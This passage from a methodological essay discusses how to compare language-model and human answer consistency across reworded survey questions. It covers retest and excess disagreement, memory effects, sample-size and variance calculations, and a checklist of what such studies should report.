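The model would look steadier than people at both temperatures in a paper that reported only the retest, and less steady at both in one that reported only excess disagreement. If a paper reported only cross-wording disagreement, the result would depend on the temperature, and this measure doesn't simply rise or fall as temperature increases. At 0.5, the model's retest disagreement would be 0.079, its cross-wording disagreement 0.163 and its excess disagreement 0.084, so its cross-wording disagreement would be lower than at either 0 or 1.

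The excess is the most relevant of the three to the argument that models lack opinions. By the squared-shift formula, a typical rewording moves the model's chance of saying "yes" by √0.04, or 20 percentage points, and a person's by √0.02, or 14 points. But the two questions that go from 0.9 to 0.3 account for nine-tenths of the model's excess at temperature 1. If a judge had rejected those rewordings because they changed the meaning, the model's excess on the other 18 questions would be 0.004. The model would then look less sensitive to wording than people, assuming their 0.02 stayed the same. At temperature 0, dropping the same two questions would lower the excess only to 0.11.

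A study should therefore publish the results for each question. Readers can then see whether a model is slightly sensitive to every rewording or very sensitive to a few, and they can judge those few for themselves.

### When people see more than one wording

People who answer a second version of a question may remember the first. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, tested this within a single survey. After about 20 minutes, 60% of respondents could reproduce their earlier answer, and the researchers estimated that 17% of these did so from memory. Neither a longer gap within the survey nor a task designed to interfere with memory made a difference. Filling the time between two wordings with other questions may therefore help less than researchers hope, which is a good reason to put the wordings in separate sessions.

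Memory distorts the comparison most when it affects only one kind of pair. Suppose that 10% of the time, a person in the invented study who remembers an earlier answer repeats it instead of answering afresh. If people recognise a question only when it comes back in the same words, retest disagreement falls from 0.17 to 0.153 while cross-wording disagreement stays at 0.19. The excess nearly doubles, from 0.02 to 0.037. Now suppose another study puts both wordings in one session and repeats the original two weeks later, and people remember their answers only within a session. Cross-wording disagreement falls to 0.171, retest disagreement stays at 0.17, and the excess shrinks to 0.001.

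In the matched study, people could still recognise identical wordings after two weeks, so the researcher should check whether the result changes after excluding the questions that participants say they remembered.

People who have already seen one wording may also react differently to another, because they try to be consistent or decide that the researcher must mean something different this time. In *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (2021), Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared designs that measure people once with those that measure them repeatedly. Over six studies, repeated measurement made the results much more precise and introduced little or no bias. *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that this conclusion rests on convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) altered the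 design of six classic political experiments in three types of sample. They also found minimal bias, but slightly weaker effects when people answered more than once.

These results are encouraging, but they show only net change, so carry-over that moves individuals in opposite directions could cancel out. The first session of the matched study provides a partial check, because nobody has seen a second wording and each question is an ordinary split-ballot experiment. If the share of "yes" answers is 10 points higher for wording A than for B in the first session, but only 7 points higher among people who switched wordings for the second, carry-over is probably shrinking the wording effect.

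### How many people, questions and wordings

Three hundred people answering 20 questions twice give 6,000 pairs of answers, about half of them mixed. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of people's excess disagreement is:

√(0.17 × 0.83 / 3,000 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 3,000) = 0.010

The 95% interval around 0.02 runs from about 0 to 0.04, so with 300 people the researcher could barely distinguish human sensitivity from zero or from the model's. With 1,200 people, the standard error would be 0.005. At the rates Li and colleagues paid, two eight-minute sessions for 1,200 people would cost £3,840. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so the researcher should calculate the interval by resampling people rather than individual answers.

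Adding more people doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The model's excess ranges from 0 on 16 questions to 0.36 on two, and its average over 20 questions has a standard error of about 0.025. If the 20 questions are a sample of all those the researcher might have asked, the 95% interval for the model's average excess runs from about −0.01 to 0.09. The true excess can't be negative, but estimates of it can. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take almost 500 questions. A study with 20 questions can reach a firm conclusion about those questions but not about opinions in general.

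Instructions that apply to every question add a further source of uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses generalizability theory to plan studies of language models. For N items, V wordings of the instruction and R runs of each prompt, a simplified form of the formula for the variance of an average is:

σ²_item / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_item×wording / (N × V) + σ²_noise / (N × V × R)

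Suppose the four variances are 0.10, 0.002, 0.02 and 0.08. With 500 items, one instruction and one run, the standard error is 0.049. The usual formula, which divides the spread of the answers by √500, gives 0.020 because it leaves out the effect of the instruction. Adding items cannot bring the true standard error below √0.002, or 0.045, but using five instructions cuts it to 0.025.

In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety ratings, wording contributed under 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of model to judge the replies contributed 43.8%. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find the main source of variance before paying for a large study. In the safety example, using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each halved the projected standard error at nine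 times the cost. Adding more, with five wordings and eight repeats, reduced it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

The pilot should use the same kind of questions as the main study. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were, but only 4% in how many it produced. The pilot should also measure noise. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), personas on the model gpt-oss-120b answered a questionnaire repeatedly at temperature 1. Their scores varied only 34% to 38% as much as the statistical model behind the questionnaire implied, so a researcher who relied on the statistical model would have overestimated the noise.

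Estimates of the separate variances can be unreliable in small studies. Shavelson and Webb report simulations in which stable estimates required at least 800 observations for the variance between persons and at least eight conditions of a facet for that facet's variance. The matched study has 12,000 human answers and 40 wordings but only two dates, so it can't estimate how much people's answers generally vary from one date to another. It can still compare retest and cross-wording disagreement.

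### A checklist for reports and readers

Lin lists the minimum that psychological studies of language models should report, including the type of claim, the unit of analysis, the exact prompts, the model version and date, and the rule for when to stop collecting data. The table adapts this list to comparisons between models and people, and its right-hand column is for readers of published claims.

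| The study should report | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- |
| The claim, and what stands for a person | A reader can't tell which human figure is the right comparison |
| Who the people were, how long they waited, and whether each one answered both identical and reworded questions | The human figure may describe other questions, a longer interval or only net change |
| Every wording, the criterion for equivalence, and when the researchers fixed the list | They may have chosen rewordings that suit one side |
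| The model's version, dates, temperature, reasoning setting and number of runs, with results at a second temperature | The verdict may depend on one setting, and nobody can repeat the test |
| How both sides answered, and results before and after removing refusals and careless answers | Scoring or cleaning may have produced the difference |
| Retest, cross-wording and excess disagreement for people and models, question by question | Noise may pass for sensitivity to wording, or a few questions may decide the result |
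| Intervals, and whether they allow for other people, questions and wordings | A thousand runs of one prompt may pass for a thousand respondents |
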